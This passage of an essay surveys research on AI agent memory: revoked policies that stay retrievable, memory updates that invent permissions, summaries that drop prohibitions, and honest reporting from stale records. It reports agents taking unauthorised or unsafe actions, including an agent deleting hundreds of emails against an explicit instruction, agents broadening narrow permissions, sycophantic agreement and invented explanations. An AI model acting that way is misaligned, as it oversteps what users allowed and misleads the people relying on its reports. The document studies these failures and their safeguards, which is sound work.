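The sceptic is right about the cause, and the remedy depends on it. Better retrieval would help an assistant that loses corrections. It would not remove an agent's incentive to resist correction, and might even help such an agent to plan. When an agent ignores a correction, researchers should therefore check what it had retrieved before they draw conclusions about its goals.

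But a lost correction differs from a forgotten birthday because it disables the means of fixing other mistakes. The user believes the matter is settled, so she has no reason to repeat the correction until the next wrong payment. Soares and colleagues' third requirement also covers safety measures that fail by accident. A shutdown button with a loose wire is a problem for corrigibility even if the agent never touched it. Losing a correction is likewise a failure of the whole system, including its memory, and is not evidence that the model is unwilling to accept correction.

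### Revoked policies in five memory systems

In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested the third and fourth premises together. They gave memory systems an old policy that permitted a harmful action and a newer one that forbade it. In one of the nine scenarios, the old policy allowed staff to send personal data to outside vendors. An agent then queried the memory with an ordinary question about the subject, read the results, and chose between a safe and an unsafe action.

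Five systems took part: Graphiti, Zep, Mem0, LangMem and cognee. When the researchers entered the old policy as already revoked, LangMem and cognee deleted it, and Mem0 hid it by default. They could not enter a revoked policy in Zep this way. Graphiti returned both policies, as did Mem0 with its filter switched off, and the old one ranked first in every scenario. On these two systems, nine language models took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials. The researchers then tried several safeguards:

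| Safeguard | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Instruction to disregard superseded facts | 37.2% |
| Check of the chosen action against current policy | 18.1% |
| Revoked records removed before the model reads | 0% |

The instruction to disregard superseded policies had little effect because the models received only the text of each policy, without its date or revoked mark, so they could not tell which one was superseded. One model, Gemma 3, did slightly worse with the instruction. Shen and colleagues suggest that the old policies ranked first because their wording was more absolute, and similarity search ranks such wording higher.

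The 43.1% does not estimate how often agents break revoked rules in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote all nine scenarios and one of the two exposed systems was exposed only with its normal filter off. The ten trials of each model on a scenario usually came out the same way, so the 1,620 trials carry less information than 1,620 independent trials would. Results ranged from 15% for one model to 60% for another. Agents acted unsafely in 81.0% of trials in the scenarios where the model's fixed instructions had no safety rule, and in 12.9% in those where they had one. These were different scenarios, so the rule may not account for the whole difference.

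The filter's perfect score also depends on records being correctly marked as revoked. When the systems had to infer the revocation from ordinary text, Graphiti recorded it in four of nine scenarios and Zep in six, while the other three systems never did. Zep's community edition did not pass the mark on to the application, so no filter could use it. The write-back problem also returned when the researchers stored an agent's unsafe decision as a new, current record. Later agents then acted unsafely in 72 to 83% of runs despite the filter. Graphiti's normal process for storing text kept few of these decisions, which limited unsafe runs to 7 to 13%.

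A second agent is a weak check if it reads the same memory as the first. Shen and colleagues had a reviewing agent ask its own question without seeing the first agent's proposal. When the first agent chose the unsafe action, the reviewer chose it too in 96.3% of runs. Filtering what every agent read from memory reduced unsafe actions to zero, but filtering only the first agent's reads would have left the reviewer using unfiltered memory.

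Shen and colleagues also built a guard for systems that do not mark revoked records. It looks for conflicting statements and withholds the older one. When dates were missing, an early version used search rank to decide which statement was older. On one system, this version withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised unsafe actions from 0% to 100%. The final version keeps both records and reports the conflict if it cannot determine which is older.

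### How updates create false permissions

The filter can remove a revoked permission only if the memory recorded the revocation correctly. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, tested this recording step. In one case, a manager lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a caterer, then restricts the permission to lunches. A purchasing database later lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The database has no authority to grant permission, but the model that maintains the memory records that the buyer may also order refreshments.

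Seven models maintained memories of such histories. The average share of unauthorised requests that agents carried out depended heavily on how the memory was written:

| How the model wrote structured memory | Unauthorised requests carried out | Legitimate requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Once, from the full history | 0.8% | 95.9% |
| Updated after each new block of events | 27.7% | 94.5% |
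| Updated, with a rebuild every three blocks | 4.3% | 96.0% |
| Updated, with an instruction to record only permissions from authorised people | 13.5% | 92.2% |

When the memory wrongly showed a permission, agents acted on it in 99.0% of trials, which strongly supports the fourth premise. The agents made no such errors when they read correct memories, and replacing a wrong memory with a correct one nearly eliminated unauthorised actions. Cerruti and colleagues describe an agent in this position as acting faithfully on an incorrect state.

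Rebuilding works only until the next mistaken update. In a small test on purchasing, agents carried out 2.5% of unauthorised requests when the rebuild came after the last misleading message, but 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild. The instruction was also unreliable. In cybersecurity tasks, it raised the rate of unauthorised actions from 10.5% to 20.4% and lowered the rate of legitimate ones from 88.4% to 78.7%.

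### When a suggestion becomes a decision

The user's correction in May has an authority that an assistant's own suggestion that automatic payment would save time lacks, because the correction came from her. If both become plain notes, "The user wants to approve payments" and "The user wants automatic payments", the notes no longer record that difference.

*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measures this loss with AuthMem-Bench, a benchmark of 350 pairs of conversations. In one conversation of each pair, the user states something herself. In the other, the same claim comes from an assistant's suggestion, a tool or a third party, and she never endorses it. The researchers combined seven designs for writing memories with seven language models.

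In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one claim the user had not endorsed was stored as if it were the user's own fact, preference or decision. The one exception avoided this only because it stored none of those claims. On average, the error occurred in 17.8% of cases. The systems avoided it mostly by forgetting the claim, which they left out in 74.0% of cases and stored with its proper status in only 8.2%.

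The researchers then gave models the stored claims without their sources and asked for an action that depended on them. The models acted about as often when the user had not authorised the action (50.3% of cases) as when she had (49.4%). Stating the source in the text of the memory, as in "the assistant suggested", lowered the rate of unauthorised actions only to 40.5%. Adding a separate label for the claim's authority lowered it to 5.8%, while the rate of authorised actions rose slightly.

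In a test of the full process, a model worked out the labels and the system stored them with the memories. Unauthorised actions fell from 59 of 350 (16.9%) to zero. Correct authorised actions stayed about the same, at 139 without labels and 140 with them. The researchers had chosen the models for this test by their results on a smaller set, so other combinations may do worse. Labels also cannot recover missing information, and the success rate was only 40% partly because the system often failed to store the claim at all.

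### What an agent must remember for a revocation to work

Suppose a company lets a manager export customer data, and the manager passes this permission on to an agent. The company later withdraws the manager's permission. The agent should lose access if the manager was its only source of permission, but keep it if the company had also authorised the agent directly. A memory that reads "The agent may export customer data" is correct in both cases before the withdrawal, but it doesn't record who gave the permission, so the agent can't use it to work out whether it still has access afterwards.

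Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *ResidualAuth*, worked out how much a system has to remember to handle every possible revocation. Suppose an owner authorises one person, who authorises a second, and so on through *N* people. Anyone earlier in this chain might also have authorised someone further along directly. There are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 such possible shortcuts, and none of them changes who currently has access, because the chain already reaches everyone. But each can decide who keeps access after a revocation. The same current permissions can therefore hide at least

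2^(*N*(*N* − 1)/2)

different situations. For the manager and the agent, *N* is 2, which gives one possible shortcut and two situations. With ten people there are 45 shortcuts and about 35 trillion situations.

A system needs only 45 bits to record which shortcuts exist, so storage space is not the difficulty. A summary that keeps only current permissions discards information needed to handle the next revocation. Suppose each shortcut is as likely to exist as not, and later questions are chosen at random. The proof then implies that a system whose memory retains at most half of the 45 bits of information will answer at least 11% of those questions wrong on average. More reasoning cannot make up for the lost information unless the system consults the original records or another source.

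The experiments used pairs of histories with the same current permissions but opposite correct answers after a revocation. GPT-5.6 got both answers right for 30 of 32 pairs when it read the full histories and for none when it read short extracts. The two extracts in each pair were identical, so no model could have told them apart. In another test, two open models updated their own memories as events arrived and got 57 and 61 of 96 pairs right. With an exact record of who had authorised whom, they got 94 and 88. The exact records fitted within the same space limit, so the models' own memories were worse because of what the models stored.

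Choi and colleagues also tested enforcement outside the model, using a program that checked each action against a trusted record. In separate runs with and without this program, the model attempted eight unauthorised actions. All eight went through without the check, and none did with it. The check stopped the model's errors from taking effect but did not improve its judgement. These were small, artificial tests with few models, and the program needed records that a summary would have lost.

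### Losing a prohibition

In the opposite failure, the agent loses a restriction that still applies. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to", according to her posts, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) records that it deleted hundreds of her emails and that she had to physically intervene to stop it.

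Yue said the method had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which a program replaces a long conversation with a summary so that the agent can continue. The agent, she said, lost her instruction during compaction. Her own account of the cause doesn't explain why the agent kept going after she sent new messages telling it to stop, since the earlier compaction could not have erased those. The agent may not have read them while it was carrying out its commands.

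*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in 100 simulated sessions with another model. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the restriction. Restating the restriction lowered the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13. Lost memory therefore explains much of the problem but not all of it, since some agents deleted emails even with the restriction in their context.

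How often summaries lose such instructions depends on the test. Wang and colleagues found that they kept only 17% on average, but the researchers had inserted many of the instructions into long histories, some of them stitched together from unrelated conversations. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 real coding sessions and found that 81% survived. This is probably a better guide to ordinary use, at least for coding. The losses were uneven:

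| Type of instruction | Lost in the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

An agent can often rediscover what it is building from its files, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation. Salle and colleagues also tracked three rules against cheating in a programming task. The prompt for the summaries explicitly requested constraints that should persist, but on average about one rule was missing from the first summary, two from the tenth, and nearly all three from the thirtieth. Lost rules never came back because each summary drew on the previous one.

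The rules most at risk are those a model would not follow without being told. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule, compacted the conversation, and then asked for something the rule forbade. No model broke a rule while it could still see the full conversation. After compaction, violations rose to 50% for company-specific rules, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, but only to 6% for general safety rules, which models often follow because of their training.

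All these losses come from summarising. Decay by disuse could also erase a prohibition, as it could the penicillin allergy, because the memory may go unused for months when nobody asks for the forbidden thing. It could erase a past correction too, and would do so soonest where the mistake is rare.

The most direct remedy is to keep restrictions out of the material that the system compresses. Chen did this by adding the rules back word for word after each summary, and violations fell to zero. Wang and colleagues used a separate component to extract restrictions before summarising, which preserved more than 90% of them. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) found that searching for lost rules afterwards is less effective. At the strongest compression, the search recovered 60% of them, compared with 2% without it, but it missed rules phrased as plain statements, a problem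 that labelling rules before compression avoids.

### Should permissions expire while prohibitions persist?

The evidence suggests that permissions should expire, while prohibitions should stay in force until someone with the authority to withdraw them does so. The rationale is that an unauthorised action does more harm than an unnecessary question. If asking the user does harm *c* and an unauthorised action does harm *L*, the agent should act without asking only when the chance that it lacks authority is below *c*/*L*.

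Suppose permissions and prohibitions both last 100 days on average and end at a constant rate, as in the validity model. A permission of age *a* has lapsed with probability 1 − e^(−*a*/100), and a prohibition of the same age is still in force with probability e^(−*a*/100). With *c* = 1, the agent should behave as follows.

| Harm of an unauthorised action | Ask about a permission after | Ask about a prohibition until |
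|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69 days | 69 days |
| 20 | 5 days | 300 days |
| 200 | 12 hours | 530 days |

The two should be treated alike when little harm can result. The more harm is possible, the more reason there is to treat them differently, so a permission to tidy a folder can last much longer than a permission to make payments. Ding and colleagues similarly conclude that the more directly a memory can lead to action, the stronger its authority and provenance should be.

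The calculation would eventually let the agent ignore a prohibition just because it is old. The proposed policy would not, and it is better here because the average of 100 days is a guess, and an agent that decides for itself that a restriction has lapsed is setting its own limits. The agent can instead ask the user whether the restriction still applies, at a cost of 1.

An expiry date does not stop an agent from applying a permission too broadly before the permission expires. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), users told coding agents during minor chores that there was no need to keep asking for confirmation. The agents then wrote notes for later sessions, such as a general rule not to ask before taking actions. Of 599 notes, 93% were broader than the original instruction. In later high-stakes tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took unsafe actions in 66 to 81% of cases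 with such notes, compared with less than 1% without them. The original transcripts, which kept the context, also raised the rate, though usually by less.

It may be safer to tie a permission to the task that justified it. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a coding agent that needs a second file to complete a change. The paper proposes that the agent get access when the task reaches that file and lose it when that part of the work is done, however long that takes. In the household bills example, the agent would be allowed to pay this month's gas bill, not all bills under £500.

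Letting permissions expire also has drawbacks. Users who are often asked to renew permissions may start approving them without reading. Some permissions also matter most when nobody can answer a renewal request. If a user lets her assistant unlock the door for paramedics, that permission should not lapse after five months without use.

### A prohibition that is out of date

Prohibitions can also become outdated. A user might tell her assistant not to mention a job offer to her colleagues until she has resigned. After she resigns, the rule is no longer needed, although she never withdrew it. Wang and colleagues' definition covers this case, because a restriction applies until the user revises or revokes it or its scope ends. The system should therefore store the end condition with the rule. If the agent can't tell whether the condition has been met, it should keep following the rule and ask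 the user.

Sticking to a remembered instruction is harder to defend when the agent cannot ask the user and doing nothing causes harm. If the user has said that nobody may enter her flat while she is away, and a pipe bursts, following the rule could ruin the flat below. She would have to name exceptions in advance, or a person she trusts to decide, because storing the rule more carefully cannot resolve the conflict.

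The experiments on revoked rules provide little evidence about how agents handle outdated prohibitions. In all eight of Shen and colleagues' policy scenarios, the old policy permitted something that the new one forbade. An agent that always obeyed the stricter of two records would have scored perfectly without knowing which was current. Such caution can also prevent authorised actions. When Zhan and colleagues gave every memory the lowest authority of any source in the conversation, unauthorised actions fell to 5.1%, but so did authorised ones.

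Lifting a prohibition is also a correction. If the user allows automatic payments again in September and the assistant still refuses to make them in October, it has failed to follow her instructions, as it did in July. This mistake will usually do her less harm, though an unpaid insurance bill could be an exception.

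## Honest reporting from old memories

An assistant that follows every instruction can still mislead people. Suppose the user who gave Leeds as her home in October asks for help with home insurance in December. The assistant could say "You live in Leeds" or "You told me in the autumn that you lived in Leeds." If she has since moved to Bristol, only the second statement is true.

The user knows where she lives and would notice the mistake, but an insurer who asked the assistant for her address would have no reason to check a plain "She lives in Leeds." Leaving out a memory's age therefore does the most harm when the listener has no other way to know that the memory may be out of date.

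### Lying, honest error and undated claims

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as telling someone something you believe to be false, intending them to believe it. An assistant whose records all point to Leeds makes an honest error, not a lie, when it gives that outdated address. It would be lying if it had already marked Leeds as out of date and gave the address anyway to get a lower premium, because it would then believe the address was false, in the functional sense of belief that applies to agents.

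An undated claim is harder to classify. The assistant takes a statement from October and presents it as a fact about December, without mentioning that it is two months old. It may never have judged whether the address is still correct. In an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is. The bridge is dangerous. On the traditional definition of deception, Michael has not deceived her, because he did not believe the bridge was unsafe. Thomas Carson proposes a definition that covers this case, since it requires only that the speaker does not believe what he gets the other person to believe.

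The dated statement can also mislead if the assistant leaves out later evidence. Suppose the user has confirmed her move to Bristol, and the assistant tells the insurer only that she gave a Leeds address in the autumn. Philosophers call this a palter, a true statement made to mislead. In the encyclopedia's example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She truthfully answers that he has been ill for two weeks, but she went out with him the night before.

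### Whether leaving out the age is dishonest

One argument for leaving dates out of claims is that people do it all the time. Someone who says "My sister lives in Leeds" may be relying on a phone call from October, and nobody expects her to mention it. Listeners know that memories can be out of date, and most of what people remember is still true. If people stay at an address for eight years on average, the validity model gives a 60-day-old address a 98% chance of being current, which makes it at least as reliable as most claims people make. An assistant that dated every fact would also be tiresome to listen to.

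An assistant that states an old memory as current fact leaves out information that the listener lacks and would want. If a man's sister says where he lives, she would probably have heard about a move, so the fact that she doesn't mention one is some evidence that he hasn't moved. The assistant hears only what the user happens to mention, yet its answer looks as if it came from a current database. It also has the memory's date in its records and could add it in three words. Marsili's *Lying and Insincerity* discusses how insincerity can vary in degree when a speaker is uncertain. On that view, an assistant that is 60% sure but speaks as if it were certain is partly insincere, even though it believes what it says.

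The second argument is stronger whenever knowing the memory's age would change what the listener does. Age makes no difference for a birthplace, so the assistant can honestly say "You were born in Hull" however old the memory is. It also matters little for an address that is 98% likely to be current. But on the invented figures used earlier, the user's remark about the Bristol lease raised the odds that she had moved to 2 to 1. If the assistant then said "You live in Leeds", it would be asserting something that its own evidence makes improbable.

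The model that wrote the answer made an honest error if a program had removed the date and the remark about the lease before the model read the record. The system as a whole still misled the insurer, and its designers could have prevented that by keeping the date.

### What an honest report needs from the record

People face a similar problem in working out where a memory came from, which psychologists call source monitoring. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) set out the standard framework. According to *Monitoring what is real*, its central claim is that memories have no labels stating their source. People infer the source from features such as sights, sounds, places and traces of their own reasoning. Someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures may conclude that she heard it on the radio.

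These inferences can be wrong. Mitchell and MacPherson (2017), in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Source Memory*, give the examples of recommending a restaurant to the friend who first told you about it, and of remembering that you took your heart medicine when you only thought about taking it. People also fill gaps in memory with whatever seems plausible. *Source memory for advertisements* describes someone who decides she must have read a claim in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the newspaper's politics.

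People can also remember a fact after losing all memory of learning it, which psychologists call source amnesia. In *Retrieval without Recollection*, Schacter, Harbluk and McLachlan (1984) studied this in patients with memory disorders. One of two experimenters read out invented facts about various people, and the researchers later tested memory for the facts and for who had read them.

Unlike a brain, an agent's store can label every record with its source. If the system discards those labels, the model has to guess the source, as people do, and it may guess badly. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave six open models the first word of a pair and either supplied the second word or had the model invent one. When asked immediately who had produced the second word, the models correctly identified all of their own. When asked only after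 a whole series of pairs, and without feedback, they correctly identified 76% of the supplied words but only 38% of their own, crediting the other 62% to someone else.

Isolated words offer few clues to their origin, so a model should be better at identifying the source of a sentence like "I live in Leeds". But an assistant that got the source wrong could treat its own guess as something the user had told it. Zhan and colleagues found a similar error in stored memories, where systems recorded an assistant's suggestion as the user's decision.

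An honest report about the user's home needs four pieces of information besides the address:

| Information | In the Leeds record | Possible mistake without it |
|---|---|---|
| Date of observation | 10 October | Treating an old address as current |
| Source | The user | Treating her sister's remark as her own |
| Last check | None since October | Treating five recalls as five confirmations |
| Observed, told or inferred | Told | Treating a guess as a statement |

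The last row is the most relevant to the Bristol example. The user told the assistant that she had signed a lease, and any claim about where she lives now is an inference from that. An honest answer would keep what she said separate from the inference: "You told me in October that you lived in Leeds, and this week you mentioned a lease in Bristol. Have you moved?"

An agent can know where a memory came from without knowing whether it is still current. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) considers a one-line memory with a link to the document it came from. If a newer document replaces that one, the link remains correct and the memory looks the same, although it is now stale. The agent can check for this by following the link, which can lead it to the replacement.

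### Dates that help and dates that mislead

*The Memory Trust Gap* tested how models respond to stale notes with and without better evidence. It used four Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each model had to choose one of three answers in 300 short scenarios. In half of the scenarios, such as a request to book the user's usual airline, only the stored note contained the answer. When that note was stale, the four models followed it 92%, 99%, 100% and 100% of the time.

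The result shows that the models used the old note, but not that they would have hidden its age in conversation. An old note is better evidence than none, and the format didn't let the models say "Last year you usually flew with United."

In the other half, the prompt also contained the current value, such as a meeting room from an authoritative calendar. Without a stale note, the models were right at least 98% of the time. The researchers then added one and made it look more convincing in steps, for example by giving it a newer date. The table shows how often each model followed the note.

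| Model size | Plain stale note | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 19% | 48% | 43% | 63% |
| 1.7 billion | 0% | 43% | 45% | 72% |
| 4 billion | 0% | 9% | 83% | 93% |
| 8 billion | 0% | 2% | 94% | 100% |

The larger models ignored a plain stale note but were the most easily misled by the most convincing one. To find out why, the researchers varied four features separately. Dating the stale note as newer than the current evidence made the two larger models 52 and 56 percentage points more likely to follow it, compared with 26 and 15 points for the two smaller ones. A one-day difference was enough, and longer gaps added little. Making the source sound official added only 11 to 14 points for models of any size.

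The larger models could read the dates correctly and relied on the item with the newer date, which is sensible when the dates are right. In a related test, adding the correct date and source to each item raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 41% to 95% and the smallest model's from 49% to 79%. StaleBench likewise found that showing correct years nearly removed the harm from outdated statements. Removing the stale item worked better still, with accuracy between 95% and 100% at every model size.

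An agent's memory can easily record wrong dates. Suppose the assistant uses the Leeds address on Tuesday and saves a summary, "Found a plumber near the user's home in Leeds." If the system dates the whole summary Tuesday, the two-month-old address will look newer than Monday's remark about Bristol. The summary should keep the October date for the address and use Tuesday only for the search. Likewise, information from an old email that the assistant reads today should keep the email's date.

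Telling the models to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect, and sometimes made them follow the stale note more often. The problem was not specific to memory, since the smallest model followed a wrong item in 62% of cases when the item was labeled "document", compared with 31% when it was labeled "memory".

All four models are small by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence about the strongest assistants. Three Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters gave broadly similar results, except that the smallest followed a lone stale note only 46% of the time. Within this range of sizes, wrong dates did more harm in larger models, so the problem may not disappear with scale, although models beyond this range might detect that a date is implausible.

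### Repeating the user's old opinions

A memory can also accurately record a mistaken belief. Suppose a user once said she had learned at school that the Great Wall of China is visible from space, and months later asks whether it is. An assistant that answers yes because of this memory is being sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with the user instead of telling her the truth.

*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by testing seven memory systems with two language models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On factual questions, DeepSeek's score fell from 74% without memory to between 56% and 63% with the memory systems, and Qwen's fell from 49% to between 26% and 36%.

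In another task, the conversation history contained both a user's view and verified evidence against it. For example, a user's favourite laptop should not win a comparison if another has better specifications. When the models read the whole history, DeepSeek followed the evidence in 60% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 1%. Some memory systems did badly because they failed to retrieve the evidence. With A-Mem, which always retrieved both the evidence and the user's view, Qwen was still right only 26% of the time.

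General warnings worked poorly. An instruction to use memory only when appropriate raised DeepSeek's score on these conflicts by 32 points when it read the whole history, but lowered its scores by 13 to 21 points on tasks that called for the user's preferences. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered scores by an average of 10 to 28 points. The models apparently responded by changing good answers or defending bad ones without checking the evidence again.

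Recording how the assistant learned something could also help here. A memory such as "The user said that her school taught this" is evidence about her schooling, and the assistant can report it without endorsing what the school taught. When a question assumes an outdated fact, the assistant should also correct the assumption, which most models tested on the STALE benchmark failed to do.

### Declining to answer when memories conflict

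Sometimes an assistant's records do not settle a question, and the honest answer is that it does not know. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky, 2026) tested whether systems recognise such cases. It used 480 invented people, each with five sources of information about the same month: a profile, a planner, self-reports, an activity log and a device log. The sources disagreed in realistic ways. For instance, planners overstated how much people would exercise, and devices missed some days.

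Systems could answer each question or skip it. GPT-5.4 skipped about 5 to 8% of questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3 under 2%, and DeepSeek V3.2 none. The best language model was right on 70.0% of questions when it had to answer all of them, and on 71.0% of those it chose to answer. A statistical method that had learned each source's typical errors skipped 21.7% of questions, which raised its accuracy from 80.3% to 85.3%. These figures imply that it would have got about 62% of the skipped questions right, so it skipped harder questions on average but also lost many correct answers.

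The comparison favours the statistical method because it learned from labelled examples that no personal assistant would have. It could also set a threshold on a numerical score, while the language models could only output a decision to answer or skip. Still, the models answered almost everything, which is a weakness in an assistant that reports on someone's life.

Skipping is also a crude response. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* includes a case where a written policy and a verbal exception disagree about what an insurance claim requires. A useful assistant would list the documents that the written policy asks for and suggest getting the exception confirmed in writing. Even when given all the relevant memories, the models detected such conflicts more reliably than they adjusted their confidence or asked a useful question.

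More accurate memory systems do not necessarily answer "I don't know" more often. In *Ground Truth First*, specific wrong answers made up 93.9% of the most accurate system's errors and 62.7% of the least accurate system's. The most accurate system still gave the fewest false answers in total, but users had little warning when it was wrong.

### When to check before speaking

An assistant can often resolve its doubt by asking the user or looking something up. The rule for acting on old permissions also works for facts: check when

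*pL* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the memory is stale, *L* is the cost of an error and *c* is the cost of checking. If jobs last four years on average, a year-old record of the user's employer has a 22% chance of being stale. Suppose it takes her half a minute to answer a question about it. The assistant should then ask whenever a mistake would cost her more than 0.5/0.22, or about 2.3 minutes.

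| Use of the employer's name | Time lost if wrong | Expected loss | Ask first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email draft that she will read | 1 minute | 0.2 minutes | No |
| Expenses form | 10 minutes | 2.2 minutes | Yes |
| Mortgage application | 3 hours | 40 minutes | Yes |

The rule assumes that a check settles the question. If checks can be wrong, they are worth making only when the result could change what the assistant does, as *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* emphasises. Suppose the user is unavailable and the assistant instead searches her recent email, which correctly confirms or contradicts the record 90% of the time. Searching costs the equivalent of half a minute, and leaving the employer's name blank costs her 10 minutes. The paper's formulas then give three ranges:

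- If an error would cost less than about 16 minutes, the assistant should fill in the name without searching.
- If it would cost between about 16 minutes and about 5 hours, it should search, then leave the name blank if the email contradicts the record.
- If it would cost more than that, it should leave the name blank without searching.

The last result holds because a 3% chance of error remains even after the email confirms the record. If an error is serious enough, that chance is too high, so the search cannot help. A perfectly reliable check would still be worthwhile however serious the error.

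*ERRAND* (2026) adds that checks use up some of the limited actions available for the task. It also assigns no value to a check when the agent is already nearly certain that a memory is current or that it is outdated. An assistant that is 99% sure the user has left her old job should stop using the old employer's name rather than spend time verifying it.

Choosing checks by their consequences can make an agent safer than checking everything. In simulated tasks, *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* reports harm in 69% of cases when agents always went ahead, 28% when they checked everything, and 7% when a program chose the checks and could block the action. Agents completed about as many tasks with this program (73.9%) as when they checked everything (74.6%), and checking cost 38% less. But the program allowed only 44% of proposed actions, compared with 63% when agents checked everything,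 so declining to act accounted for much of the added safety.

### Too many questions and caveats

The rule treats each question separately, but a letter that draws on ten old facts could require ten questions. Answering them could take the user five minutes, and she might stop reading them carefully. The assistant can reduce this burden by asking about several facts at once, or by showing her the draft with the doubtful facts marked.

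Giving a memory's date is often quicker than asking the user whether it is still true. A user who reads "I have Corvida as your employer, as of last December" can correct the name if it is wrong. The date helps less when the listener cannot tell whether the fact has changed. If an insurer asks for the user's address, the date would show that the record is two months old but not whether the user has moved, so the assistant should ask the user before it replies.

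Caveats also lose their value if every answer has one. If the assistant adds "this may be out of date" to both a birthplace and a month-old travel plan, the user cannot tell which one to check. This is a failure of honesty as well as style, because it expresses the same doubt about a fact that is almost certainly true and one that is probably false. The assistant should state stable facts plainly and add caveats only to facts that may have changed.

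### What an agent can say after deletion

Deleting an outdated record keeps the assistant from presenting it as current, but may leave it unable to give an honest account of the past. Suppose a user told the assistant in October that she lived in Leeds, and in November it booked her a dentist there. It later replaced her Leeds address with one in Bristol. In January she asks why it chose a dentist in Leeds. Its memory now contains only the Bristol address, so it cannot say that it relied on what she told it in October. It might instead make up a plausible explanation, as people do when they forget a source, and say that the Leeds dentist had better reviews.

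Losing the record is not itself deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the film *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, in which a company erases its clients' memories of past relationships. The company makes them ignorant without giving them a false belief, which many philosophers would not call deception. The assistant would be dishonest if it later presented an invented reason as a memory. The honest reply would be "I no longer have a record of why I chose it."

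To answer the question properly, the assistant needs the address it had stored at the time, the date the address changed, and a link from the booking to the record used to make it. Zep's timestamps can supply the first two.

Deletion can also prevent a later correction. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* describes an agent that finds a newer document by following the link from its memory to the original. If someone deletes the original and the link but leaves the one-line memory, the agent keeps the claim but can no longer check it.

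If a user asks the assistant to forget her old address for her safety, her safety matters more than anyone's interest in a full history. The assistant can delete the address and keep only a note that it deleted something at her request. If she later asks why it made a booking, it can tell her that the reason involved information she asked it to erase. If someone else asks, even that answer may reveal too much, so the assistant can decline to discuss her records without saying anything false.
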